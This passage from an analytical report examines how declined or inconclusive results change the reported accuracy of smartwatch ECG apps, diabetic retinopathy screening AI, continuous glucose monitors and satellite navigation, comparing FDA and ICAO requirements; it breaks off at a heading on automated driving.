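
| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inconclusive |
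|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 6 | 85% | 75% | 18% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 3 | 85% | 75% | 17% |
| Fitbit Sense | 66% | 79% | 21% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 79% | 69% | 26% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 58% | 75% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that inconclusive recordings lowered the devices' sensitivity and specificity, so these figures evidently count such recordings against the devices. The Apple Watch's sensitivity is almost the same as the 85.2% from Apple's own study. The American College of Cardiology's *Smart Device Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) notes that accuracy was similar across devices when only interpretable recordings were counted. If so, the Withings watch must have declined to classify recordings from people in atrial fibrillation especially often, because its sensitivity was far below the KardiaMobile's even though it declined slightly fewer recordings overall.

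Doctors could read nearly all the recordings. The Basel researchers report that manual review identified the rhythm in 955 of 969 inconclusive recordings (99%). But five devices and 201 patients could have produced only about 210 inconclusive recordings, so the 969 must include most of the recordings in the study. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026), a review from the same hospital, reports that cardiologists could interpret 95% of inconclusive recordings and that software from other companies can reduce inconclusive results to between 1% and 4%.

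*Accuracy of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection Over Time* (Isenegger, Mannhart and colleagues, 2024) tested the same five devices on 247 patients over about two years of software updates. Of 1,235 recordings, 16% were inconclusive. The share fell from 14% to 6% for the Apple Watch and from 22% to 14% for the Withings watch, and it also fell for the other three devices, but none of these trends was statistically significant. With so few patients, the study cannot rule out a real improvement, and Stump and colleagues think better algorithms probably did reduce the number of inconclusive results.

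The choice of method can also change which of two products looks better. *Diagnostic Performance of Single-Lead Electrocardiograms from the Apple Watch and CART Ring* (Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) compared the watch with a ring that also records an ECG. The Oxford-led study included 483 patients with cardiovascular disease at three UK hospitals. Each patient used both devices, with a 12-lead ECG running at the same time. The watch declined 97 recordings (20%) and the ring 9 (2%).

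| Treatment of declined recordings | Watch: sensitivity | Watch: specificity | Ring: sensitivity | Ring: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84.8% | 91.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| Counted as errors | 69.1% | 72.6% | 84.6% | 89.9% |

The watch and the ring look equally accurate when declined recordings are left out, but the ring is clearly better when those recordings count as errors. A buyer who saw only the first row would not know that the watch declines recordings ten times as often as the ring.

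The watch in this study used Apple's first algorithm, and the patients had more heart disease than most people who buy the watch. Leaving out the recordings the watch declined to classify explains only part of the gap between this study and Apple's, because sensitivity on the recordings it did classify was still only 84.8%, compared with 98.3% in Apple's study.

About half of the recordings that the watch declined were of high quality, and doctors correctly identified the rhythm in 74 of the 97. Whether a recording is "classifiable" therefore depends as much on the limits of Apple's software as on the recording's quality. The watch declined to classify recordings from a third of the 48 patients with atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, two related rhythm disorders. Of the patients with an inconclusive result, 55% had some form of atrial rhythm disorder, compared with 50% of all patients,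 so an inconclusive result barely changed the likelihood that a patient had one.

### The case for the FDA's choice

People use the app at home, without a prescription. If a result is inconclusive, they lose 30 seconds and can try again for free. The FDA authorised the app for information only and expects users to consult a professional before acting on a result. A wrong answer could falsely reassure someone or lead to unnecessary procedures, so it seems better for the app to decline a doubtful recording than to guess. The watch also saves the recording, and a doctor can often read one that the software couldn't.

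Some evidence supports the argument about trying again. In the Belgian study *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, published in 2025, 122 heart patients had up to three attempts with each device. About 11% had trouble getting a usable Apple Watch recording, but only 4 people (3%) still had no answer after those attempts. The researchers report 100% sensitivity for the watch, based on the 27 of 30 patients in atrial fibrillation who got an answer. Counting the other three as missed lowers it to 90%. The study enrolled only people in normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, which probably made the task easier.

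A second attempt is less likely to help if the heart is still beating too fast or has frequent extra beats. In Apple's study, though, 49 of the 68 inconclusive results were unreadable recordings, so another attempt might have resolved many of them. In the UK study, only 12 of the 97 inconclusive results were poor recordings, partly because the researchers had already allowed a second attempt when interference spoiled the first. Briosa e Gala and colleagues cite a study in which repeating Apple Watch recordings reduced the number of inconclusive results but produced more false positives. Apple could have measured the effect of a second attempt because each participant made three recordings, but it analysed only the first.

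When the app declines to classify a recording, its advice to see a doctor is limited. According to the FDA's summary, the app advises users with an unclassified result to talk to a doctor if they get it repeatedly or feel unwell. It tells users with a poor reading only that the ECG is inconclusive and that the watch will save it. In Apple's study, 30 of the 37 people in atrial fibrillation whose recordings the app declined to classify had poor readings.

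Smartwatches can still find many cases that doctors would otherwise miss. HMP Global Learning Network's *Smartwatch Screening Detects More Atrial Fibrillation in High-Risk US Adults* describes EQUAL, a randomised trial in older people at increased risk of stroke. Doctors diagnosed new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the group that used smartwatches and 2.3% of the group that received usual care. An app that gives a result seven times out of eight is a clear gain for someone who would otherwise have had no ECG. But the trial's system sent ECGs to clinicians automatically, while people who buy their own watch usually have to arrange follow-up themselves.

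## Eye disease screening: coverage as a separate result

When the FDA authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR in April 2018, five months before Apple's ECG app, it published coverage as a main result alongside sensitivity and specificity. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best if doctors find the disease early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. IDx designed the system for family doctors' offices, where it gives a result without a specialist looking at the retinal photographs. It was the first AI system in any medical field that the FDA authorised to work this way.

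### Up to six attempts before "insufficient quality"

Office staff take two photographs of each eye and send them to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether they show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they pass, another algorithm looks for signs of disease. If the system reports "more than mild" retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. If it reports no such disease, the patient should come back in 12 months. If the photographs fail the check, the system reports "insufficient quality".

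In the trial, a patient received that output only after many attempts. The operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. They could try three times. If the photographs still failed, staff gave the patient drops that widen (dilate) the pupils, and the operator could try three more times. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reprints the FDA's decision summary, which shows how many attempts people needed:

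| Attempts needed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| One | 64.7% |
| Two or three | 11.7% |
| Four to six, after eye drops | 23.6% |

These shares add up to 100%, so they evidently describe only the people who eventually got a result. Without the drops, coverage would have been about 73% instead of 96%. Apple counted only each person's first recording, so the two studies' coverage figures are not directly comparable.

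The label is stricter than Apple's advice to users. If a test gives no result, the label tells doctors to repeat it straight away or send the patient to an eye specialist. It also warns that a patient whose photographs fail even after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract.

### What the declined cases do to the results

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. After the test, professional photographers took more detailed pictures of the same eyes through dilated pupils, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The majority grading was the reference standard. The FDA's summary gives these results for people with a grading:

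| IDx-DR's result | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 208 | 649 |

The published sensitivity and specificity leave out the 38 people whose photographs were of insufficient quality. The other methods give different figures:

| Treatment of the 38 declined cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
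|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Counted as errors | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 85.7% (556 of 649) |
| Counted as referrals (positive) | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 85.7% (556 of 649) |
| Counted as negative | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 90.0% (584 of 649) |

Counting declined cases as referrals fits the label best, because a doctor who follows the label will send these patients to a specialist unless another attempt succeeds. This method raises sensitivity slightly but increases the number of people referred unnecessarily from 65 to 93.

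Retinopathy was about as common among the patients the system declined to assess (26%) as among those it assessed (24%), so an "insufficient quality" result was a poor indicator of whether a patient had the disease. The system might still have done worse on the declined cases, since a blurred photograph is harder to read whether or not the eye is healthy.

### How the trial tested its thresholds

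The FDA's summary lists "performance thresholds" of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity falls below its threshold if declined cases count as errors or as negative results, but both measures stay above their thresholds if declined cases count as referrals.

However, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, the trial's statistical plan only required them to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher thresholds of 85.0% and 82.5% were the performance they assumed when calculating how many patients they needed. The paper's abstract nevertheless compares the results with the higher thresholds and reports that the system exceeded them.

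Under the trial's rule, IDx-DR passes however the declined cases are counted, because there were few of them and the required minimums were low. If they all count as errors, the lower ends of the margins of error are about 77% for sensitivity and 83% for specificity. Apple's study required the lower end to be above its own goals. If the IDx-DR trial had likewise required a lower end above 85% for sensitivity, the system would have failed even with the declined cases left out, because that lower end was 81.9%.

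### The "worst case" and the missing patients

The FDA's summary also reports a "worst case" sensitivity of 80.7%. This calculation makes assumptions about people who had no reference grading from the reading centre. It does not count declined cases as errors. The FDA puts the number of ungraded people at 35 and describes the calculation as assuming that all of them had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues put the number at 40 and describe assuming that the correct answer was always the opposite of the system's.

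The two numbers differ because the FDA's summary itself counts the exclusions in two ways. Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 are missing from the main results. In one place the summary divides them into 40 without a grading and 33 without a result from IDx-DR, and in another into 35 and 38. Perhaps five people had neither and ended up in a different group each time. A later FDA document on the same trial contains a third count, and the choice affects the recalculated figures:

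| Source of the count | Declined cases | With the disease | Sensitivity, declined counted as errors | Specificity, declined counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA summary, 2018 | 38 | 10 | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| Abràmoff and colleagues | 33 | 10 | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| FDA clearance, 2022 | 31 | 5 | 85.2% | 85.9% |

Whether sensitivity ends up above or below 85.0% therefore depends on five patients whom the documents count differently.

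The 73 people missing from the main results differed from those included. About 48% had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not assess, compared with 10% of those included. They were also more often 65 or older (48% compared with 31%) and more often Black (47% compared with 28%). Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference only for the lens, but the gap between Black participants and everyone else looks too large to be chance when tested on its own. The published breakdown combines people whom IDx-DR declined with people who had no grading, so it does not show how much of the gap came from the system.

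### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three FDA-cleared systems, IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt (Eyenuk) and AEYE-DS (AEYE Health). The makers of the two newer systems also kept coverage separate from accuracy, but they planned more explicitly for declined cases.

The FDA cleared EyeArt in August 2020 by comparison with IDx-DR. EyeArt gives separate results for more than mild retinopathy and for vision-threatening retinopathy. The public summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt* includes full tables with a row for "ungradable" eyes, as well as a measure called "sensitivity considering ungradables", which counts them as errors. These are the figures for the largest group, 335 people at primary care sites:

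| Result for each eye | Ungradable eyes left out | Ungradable eyes counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease: sensitivity | 92.9% (92 of 99) | 88.5% (92 of 104) |
| More than mild disease: specificity | 85.6% (457 of 534) | 83.1% (457 of 550) |
| Vision-threatening disease: sensitivity | 91.7% (22 of 24) | 78.6% (22 of 28) |
| Vision-threatening disease: specificity | 92.2% (553 of 600) | 89.6% (553 of 617) |

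Coverage was about 97% for both kinds of result, but sensitivity for vision-threatening disease drops by 13 percentage points when ungradable eyes count as errors. EyeArt declined only 21 eyes that the reading centre could grade for this disease. Four of them (19%) had it, compared with 4% of the eyes EyeArt answered. Those four eyes could belong to as few as two people, so the difference may be due to chance. But a doctor could not detect such a problem from the 97% coverage figure alone. Coverage has to be reported separately for people with and without the disease, as these tables allow.

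The paper on the trial, *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), covers a larger group of 893 patients. In its main analysis, which used photographs taken without eye drops, EyeArt gave a result for 87.4% of eyes. When staff used drops to dilate the pupils of patients with ungradable photographs and tried again, coverage rose to 97.4%, with similar accuracy. Offices that do not use eye drops can expect coverage closer to the lower figure. The researchers also planned a worst-case calculation as a secondary outcome.

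AEYE Health's trial protocol for AEYE-DS, *Pivotal Prospective Clinical Trial to Demonstrate the Efficacy and Safety of AEYE-DS* (2021), requires the lower end of the margin of error to reach 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. This is a harder test than the one for IDx-DR. It includes only people with a valid result, but the protocol adds a second calculation that counts every declined case as an error, as in an intention-to-diagnose analysis. Missing the goals in the second calculation would not make the trial a failure.

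AEYE Health reported a sensitivity of 93.0%, a specificity of 91.4% and coverage above 99% with a desktop camera, according to Modern Retina's *Results for AI algorithm for autonomous screening detection of diabetic retinopathy*. Its system, AEYE-DS, needed one photograph of each eye, while IDx-DR and EyeArt use two, so a bad photograph had fewer chances to prevent a result. At such high coverage, how declined cases are counted has little effect on sensitivity and specificity unless an unusually large share of them have the disease.

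### The 2022 update to IDx-DR

In June 2022 the FDA cleared a version of IDx-DR with a new algorithm for checking image quality. Digital Diagnostics, as the company is now called, ran the old and new versions on photographs from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reprints the public summary, in which coverage, renamed "diagnosability", is one of three main endpoints.

| | Old version (2.0) | New version (2.3) |
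|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 96.35% (819 of 850) | 95.18% (809 of 850) |
| Sensitivity, declined cases left out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Specificity, declined cases left out | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Sensitivity, declined cases counted as errors | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Specificity, declined cases counted as errors | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The new version looks slightly better if declined cases are left out and slightly worse if they count as errors. It declined ten more people and gave five fewer right answers and five fewer wrong ones. If it had declined ten more people at random, it would have lost about nine right answers and avoided only one wrong one, so the new check seems to have picked out difficult photographs, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

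The comparison may also understate the new version's coverage. In the original trial, operators stopped taking photographs as soon as the old version accepted them. In a doctor's office, the new version would have rejected some of those photographs, and the operator would have tried again, perhaps successfully. On the first set of photographs, before any retries or eye drops, the new version's coverage was higher, at 64.9% compared with 62.7% for the old version.

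The summary gives no minimum for diagnosability and no discussion of whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of coverage. The FDA found the two versions substantially equivalent. The company published results calculated three ways, with declined cases left out, counted as errors, and counted as correct, so readers can judge the trade-off. They could not do this with Apple's public summary of ECG 2.0.

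### What the regulation requires

The decision on IDx-DR created the category "retinal diagnostic software device" (21 CFR 886.1100), whose special controls also apply to EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Makers must evaluate sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values "across the range of available device outcomes", under the expected conditions of use. They must give a margin of error for each figure and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must also provide a training programme on taking good photographs and test whether it works. The labelling must summarise the system's performance "for each output".

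The controls do not mention coverage by name or set a minimum for it. Arguably, makers must report on "insufficient quality" because it is an available outcome and an output. The three companies did measure coverage, but the wording does not clearly require the next company to do so or specify how to count declined cases.

The FDA seems to have treated unreadable photographs mainly as a problem of operator skill. Its list of risks for the category includes operators failing to provide good enough images, and its remedies are labelling, training and usability testing. Training can correct poor focus, but some photographs are unreadable because the patient has a cataract. For the Cognoa autism aid, by contrast, the FDA listed "no result" as a risk of the device itself.

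The closest thing to a minimum for coverage was in the usability testing, where IDx had to show that newly trained operators could take four good photographs of at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure. The result was 96%. AEYE Health's protocol uses the same 80% target, for at least two photographs. Such a target only loosely limits how many cases a system can decline. If IDx-DR had declined 20% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it, and had been as accurate on the rest, its published accuracy figures would have stayed the same, but counting the declined cases as errors would have given a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 72%.

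### Coverage in everyday use

In ordinary clinics, IDx-DR has declined more patients than in the trial. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* describes 1,350 patients screened with IDx-DR between January 2021 and January 2023. The system rejected the photographs of 209 patients as insufficient, so its coverage was 84.5%. Two retina specialists agreed with all 795 results that showed no retinopathy, but the researchers had excluded the 209 declined patients from the accuracy analysis because poor images could lead to wrong classifications.

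*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with another system, RetCAD. The researchers excluded 84 patients, about 10% of the original group, because IDx-DR rejected their photographs as insufficient. They then excluded 21 more because RetCAD rejected theirs and 2 because the human graders did, which left 758. Both systems' accuracy figures therefore describe only patients whose photographs both systems and the graders accepted, and don't reflect either system's ability to read photographs the other rejected.

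Good photography can nearly eliminate unusable images. In the Spanish study *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, staff of an established screening programme took 1,996 photographs without eye drops, four for each patient. All but four were good enough for EyeArt and the doctors, and the researchers excluded only one patient, who had an advanced cataract. Coverage in EyeArt's own trial was 87.4%. The large difference suggests that coverage depends heavily on the clinic and its patients, so one trial's figure is a poor predictor of coverage at another clinic.

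How a system handles a single bad photograph also affects coverage. EyeArt's trial reported results for each eye. But when researchers in Oslo used EyeArt for *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, it reported both eyes as ungradable if either one was. They got around this by uploading the photographs of the good eye twice. Coverage per patient can therefore be noticeably lower than coverage per eye, and clinic staff may find workarounds that the maker never tested.

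Very high coverage can mean that a system is answering in cases it should decline. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested an AI system on 686 eyes at a community health centre in India. The system answered for 682 of them (99%). Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, but the system declined only 4 of these. It answered for all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had cataracts.

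The software may have been able to read some photographs that people could not, but the study cannot show this because human grading was the reference standard. On the eyes that people could grade, it detected 79% of cases that needed referral and only 26.5% of those with macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. A minimum coverage requirement on its own would favour this system over IDx-DR, although this system might have been safer if it had declined more often.

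Reviews often leave out coverage. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, published in August 2026, describes an earlier national programme in Thailand in which Google's system screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The review gives the system's accuracy (94.7%), sensitivity (91.4%) and specificity (95.4%) for vision-threatening disease, but not the share of patients who got no result. It does mention image quality and the capacity to see referred patients as important limits on such screening.

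### When a referral is a safe outcome

Counting a declined case as a referral assumes that the patient will see a specialist. The FDA argued that an unnecessary referral after a false positive from IDx-DR adds no significant risk, because an annual examination by a specialist is already standard care for people with diabetes. By the same reasoning, a patient whose case is declined is no worse off than before the test. But IDx-DR is meant to help people who were not having those examinations, and some of them will still not go when referred.

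In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, only 16 of the 25 who tested positive (64%) saw a specialist within six months. Those who did not were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but the group was too small to establish a difference. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) in a US programme for adults had a follow-up appointment within three months, against 12% in the comparison group.

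If 64% of referred patients attended, about six of the ten people with retinopathy whom IDx-DR declined would see a specialist. If 35.5% attended, three or four would. Poor attendance would also affect the 173 people whose disease the system detected, and because that group is much larger, it would leave far more people untreated there than among the ten. Attendance might be lower among declined patients, since hearing that a photograph was unclear is less alarming than hearing that it showed disease.

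Patients seem more likely to attend a referral when they get their result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended when they learned at once that they needed a referral, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human grader. Patients whom IDx-DR declines to assess can benefit in the same way if staff refer them before they leave.

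Referring every declined patient also takes up specialists' time. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* shows how large this burden can become, although people rather than AI graded the photographs. The network, which served US clinics for low-income patients, carried out 13,923 examinations and recommended follow-up or referral for 5,709 patients. The reason was poor image quality in 59% of those cases and diabetic eye disease in 28%. Where appointments are scarce, referrals for poor photographs can delay treatment for people who need it.

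Eye drops considerably reduce unnecessary referrals. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* counted ungradable photographs as positive because the researchers wanted to measure the accuracy of referrals. The two doctors who graded the photographs had specificities of 70.4% and 76.2% without drops, and 89.2% and 91.5% with them. Sensitivity changed little.

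A clinic can check whether the patients it refers get follow-up care. In the Indian study *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, staff told both patients with ungradable photographs and patients with disease that needed referral to visit the district hospital. A month later, staff phoned to ask whether the patients had gone and what the diagnosis was. The FDA's special controls for eye-screening software require a warning that patients must be advised to get follow-up care, but they do not require makers to find out how many patients receive it after the software declines to give a result.

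## Glucose sensors, satellite navigation and automated driving: limits on gaps

A heart rhythm app or an eye-screening system gives one result per test, and a person who gets no result can usually try again or see a specialist. Other systems have to give answers continuously, and a gap can itself be dangerous. An insulin pump that adjusts doses automatically needs a steady supply of glucose readings. A pilot descending through cloud can lose guidance close to the ground, and a driver who has been reading may have only seconds to take over from an automated driving system.

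For glucose sensors, satellite navigation and automated driving, each expected reading or moment of service is a case, and a gap is a run of declined cases. Many of these systems are not AI in the usual sense, but their regulators have had to decide how much missing output to allow.

### Glucose sensors: numbers for accuracy, words for gaps

A continuous glucose monitor estimates a person's blood sugar every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. The FDA authorised the Dexcom G6 through the De Novo route in March 2018, a month before it authorised IDx-DR. This created a new category for "integrated" monitors, which can send their readings to other devices such as automatic insulin pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the category to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355.

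The special controls set seven minimums for how many readings must be close to a laboratory measurement of blood glucose. To pass, a monitor's adult results must be above each minimum even at the lower end of their margin of error. The table compares these minimums with adult results for a later model, the Dexcom G7, from the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*. Readings are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

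| Sensor reading | How close to blood glucose | Minimum | G7, lower end of margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 90.0% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 15% | 70% | 83.8% |
| Above 180 | Within 15% | 80% | 91.1% |
| Below 70 | Within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.1% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 40% | 99% | 99.3% |
| Above 180 | Within 40% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Whole range | Within 20% | 87% | 93.3% |

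Four more limits cover the most dangerous errors. For example, the sensor must never read below 70 when the person's blood glucose is above 180, because a pump might then withhold insulin from someone who needs it.

All of these limits apply to "iCGM measurements", meaning the readings that the monitor gives. A monitor could therefore meet them all more easily by giving no reading whenever its signal was doubtful. A separate clause requires the maker to show that, throughout the sensor's life, the device has no "clinically significant gaps" in its data that would prevent connected devices from working as intended. The label must also describe how often gaps occur and how long they last.

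The regulation therefore sets numerical limits for accuracy but not for coverage. It does not define a "clinically significant" gap, and the FDA did not explain why it set no figure. The likely reason is that the acceptable length of a gap depends on the connected device. An insulin pump may be able to continue safely through ten minutes without a reading but not through two hours, and different pumps may respond to a gap differently.

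Even so, these controls are stricter about declined cases than those for autism aids, heart rhythm apps or eye-screening software. The FDA listed the loss of readings as a separate health risk because people cannot make treatment decisions without them. It set a specific requirement to address that risk, so a maker cannot get clearance on accuracy alone.

### What the clearances report

The FDA cleared the G7 in December 2022. The sensor is supposed to last ten days and give a reading every five minutes. In the main study, 460 sensors worn on the arm delivered 99.4% of expected readings.

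The missing 0.6% is about nine minutes a day, or 17 readings over ten days. Seventeen separate five-minute gaps would probably do little harm, but a single gap of nearly an hour and a half could hide a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The average is the same in both cases, which is why the label has to give the frequency and length of gaps. The FDA's public summary gives only the average for each day.

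The 99.4% also leaves out sensors that had already failed:

| Day of wear | Sensors counted | Share of expected readings delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 438 | 99.7% |
| 7 | 414 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 374 | 98.1% |

Only 79% of the sensors lasted the full ten days. Some came unstuck, but the software identified 66 of the 460 (14.3%) as faulty and would have shut them off. Shutting off is also a way of declining to answer, because the device stops giving readings when its signal is no longer reliable. However, the number of expected readings excludes any that a sensor would have given after it shut off.

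Measuring every sensor over the full ten days lowers coverage from 99.4% to about 91%. Among adults, 94.1% of readings were within 20% of blood glucose. Counting all the missing readings as inaccurate would lower this to roughly 86%, just under the regulation's minimum of 87%. That method is too harsh a measure of everyday use, because a person whose sensor fails can put on a new one and have readings again within 30 minutes. But to do so, they need to have a spare sensor with them and notice the failure, which is less certain at night.

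Failure rates also differ between groups, which the average does not show. About 19% of adults' sensors failed early, compared with 25% of those worn on the arm by children and teenagers. Half of the 16 sensors that children aged 2 to 6 wore on the buttocks lasted to day 10. The label must describe gaps separately for each group of users and each place on the body. It need not do so for low, normal and high blood sugar, although a gap matters most when blood sugar is low.

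Sensors in the main study stored their readings instead of sending them to a phone, so the 99.4% figure does not include losses during transmission. Dexcom tested live transmission in a second study of 60 people, but the public summary does not include its results.

The Eversense 365 is an implanted sensor that lasts up to a year. The FDA cleared it under a sister regulation, 21 CFR 862.1357. The FDA's decision summary allows a rough comparison:

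| | Dexcom G7 | Eversense 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended life | 10 days | 365 days |
| Readings within 20% of blood glucose | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Expected readings delivered | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Sensors that lasted the full period | 79% | 90% |
| Warm-up without readings | 30 minutes | 24 hours |

The two coverage figures measure slightly different things. Dexcom counted readings that the sensor calculated, while Senseonics, which makes the Eversense, counted readings that the system received. Both counted only "expected" readings, which presumably leaves out the warm-up. A maker that chooses which readings to expect has considerable control over its coverage figure. A failed Eversense also leaves its user without readings for longer than a failed G7, because a health professional has to insert the replacement and the new sensor needs another day to warm up.

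Makers can also trade accuracy for coverage. In December 2020 the FDA cleared a new algorithm for the Dexcom G6 that handles noisy signals differently "to improve data availability". According to the public summary reprinted by Innolitics, the new version still met the accuracy limits. The summary does not give coverage before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how many readings users gained.

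A glucose monitor can give partial information instead of an exact number. The G7 reports only values from 40 to 400 mg/dL and shows "LOW" or "HIGH" for anything outside that range. In Dexcom's separate check of these results, 286 of 298 "LOW" results (96%) came when blood glucose was below 80 mg/dL, and all 356 "HIGH" results came when it was above 280 mg/dL. A user can act on either result. If the display shows neither a number nor a trend arrow, the instructions tell the user to test blood from a finger prick with a meter.

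### Satellite navigation: three separate limits

Aviation regulators put numbers on silence, and the number depends on when the silence occurs. Aircraft can use satellite signals to find their position, including during the descent to a runway. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the performance requirements, which use these terms:

- *Accuracy* is how close the calculated position usually is to the true one.
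- *Integrity* is protection against a dangerously wrong position without a timely warning.
- *Continuity* is the likelihood that the service, once a pilot has begun an operation such as an approach, will last without an unplanned interruption.
- *Availability* is the share of time in which the service meets all the other requirements, so that a pilot can begin.

In flight, a receiver calculates an upper bound on its position error, called the protection level. It cannot measure the error itself because it has no independent way to find the aircraft's true position. The bound depends on how many satellites are in view, how they are spread across the sky and how large the error in each signal might be. Engineers design the calculation so that the true error should extremely rarely exceed the bound.

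The receiver then compares this bound with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the bound is below the limit, the receiver continues to give guidance. If the bound rises above the limit, the receiver warns the crew that they cannot rely on it. These invented examples use a vertical alert limit of 50 metres:

| True error | Receiver's bound | What happens |
|---|---|---|
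| 5 m | 30 m | Guidance continues, correctly |
| 5 m | 60 m | The receiver withdraws guidance that was in fact good |
| 60 m | 70 m | The receiver withdraws guidance that was dangerous |
| 60 m | 30 m | Guidance continues although it is dangerous |

The last row is a failure of integrity. The second and third rows count against availability before the pilot begins the approach and against continuity afterwards. As with a classifier's confidence threshold, a more cautious bound makes the outcome in the last row rarer but the one in the second row more common. In aviation, though, the designer has to keep both within set limits.

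### What the requirements for one approach permit

ICAO's *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018) gives figures for each type of operation. The figures below are for APV-I, an approach in which satellites guide the aircraft both sideways and vertically.

| Requirement | Figure | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16 m horizontally and 20 m vertically, 95% of the time | Larger errors 5% of the time |
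| Alert limit | 40 m horizontally, 50 m vertically | No larger error without a warning, except as integrity allows |
| Time to alert | 10 seconds | A dangerous error for up to 10 seconds before the warning |
| Integrity | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷ in any approach | One failure in 5 million approaches |
| Continuity | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds | One interruption in 125,000 periods of 15 seconds |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 | Between 3.7 days and 5 minutes a year without service |

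Suppose pilots plan a million of these approaches at random times, each lasting two and a half minutes, and the service only just meets the lowest requirements. The service would be unavailable for about 10,000 of them and would fail during about 80 of the rest. In about one in every 5 million approaches, it would give a dangerously wrong position without a timely warning.

These limits are stricter for more dangerous failures. A pilot who learns before the descent that the service is unavailable can use other equipment, wait or land elsewhere. A pilot who loses guidance halfway down must break off the approach and climb away, a routine manoeuvre that still adds work and risk. A pilot who trusts a wrong position may fly into the ground. ICAO therefore tolerates loss of service far more readily than wrong positions, and more readily before the approach than during it.

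The limits are also worded differently. The integrity requirement applies "in any approach", so a provider cannot offset a dangerous day with several safe ones. The continuity requirement for this type of approach applies to the average risk over time, so interruptions may be more frequent on some days if they are rarer on others.

The availability figure is a range because the right number depends on what else the pilot can use. According to ICAO, a system becomes practical at the lower figures but cannot replace other navigation aids. Away from airports, the higher figures are adequate for satellite navigation to be the only aid in an area. ICAO also considers traffic, weather, radar coverage and the length of outages. A certifier of an AI system could likewise accept lower coverage where a specialist is available than where the system is the only source of an answer.

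These requirements apply to the satellite signals combined with a "fault-free" receiver, which the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *MC 05 2020* (2020) describes as one with no failures that affect integrity, availability or continuity. They do not cover receiver failures. National authorities put the standards into effect, and a country whose rules differ must notify ICAO. The framework still separates errors from gaps in service. Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026) describes navigation requirements in terms of accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability.

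Gaps in service (continuity) are also much easier to check than dangerous errors (integrity). To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 5 million approaches, an authority would need about 15 million approaches without one, so engineers have to rely largely on models of how satellites fail. By the same calculation, testing continuity would take 375,000 periods of 15 seconds without an interruption, or about 65 days of recording if the periods are independent. An authority can also count interruptions without knowing the aircraft's true position. It is therefore hard to argue that a limit on gaps would be less practical than a limit on errors.

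### Automated driving: rules for each handover

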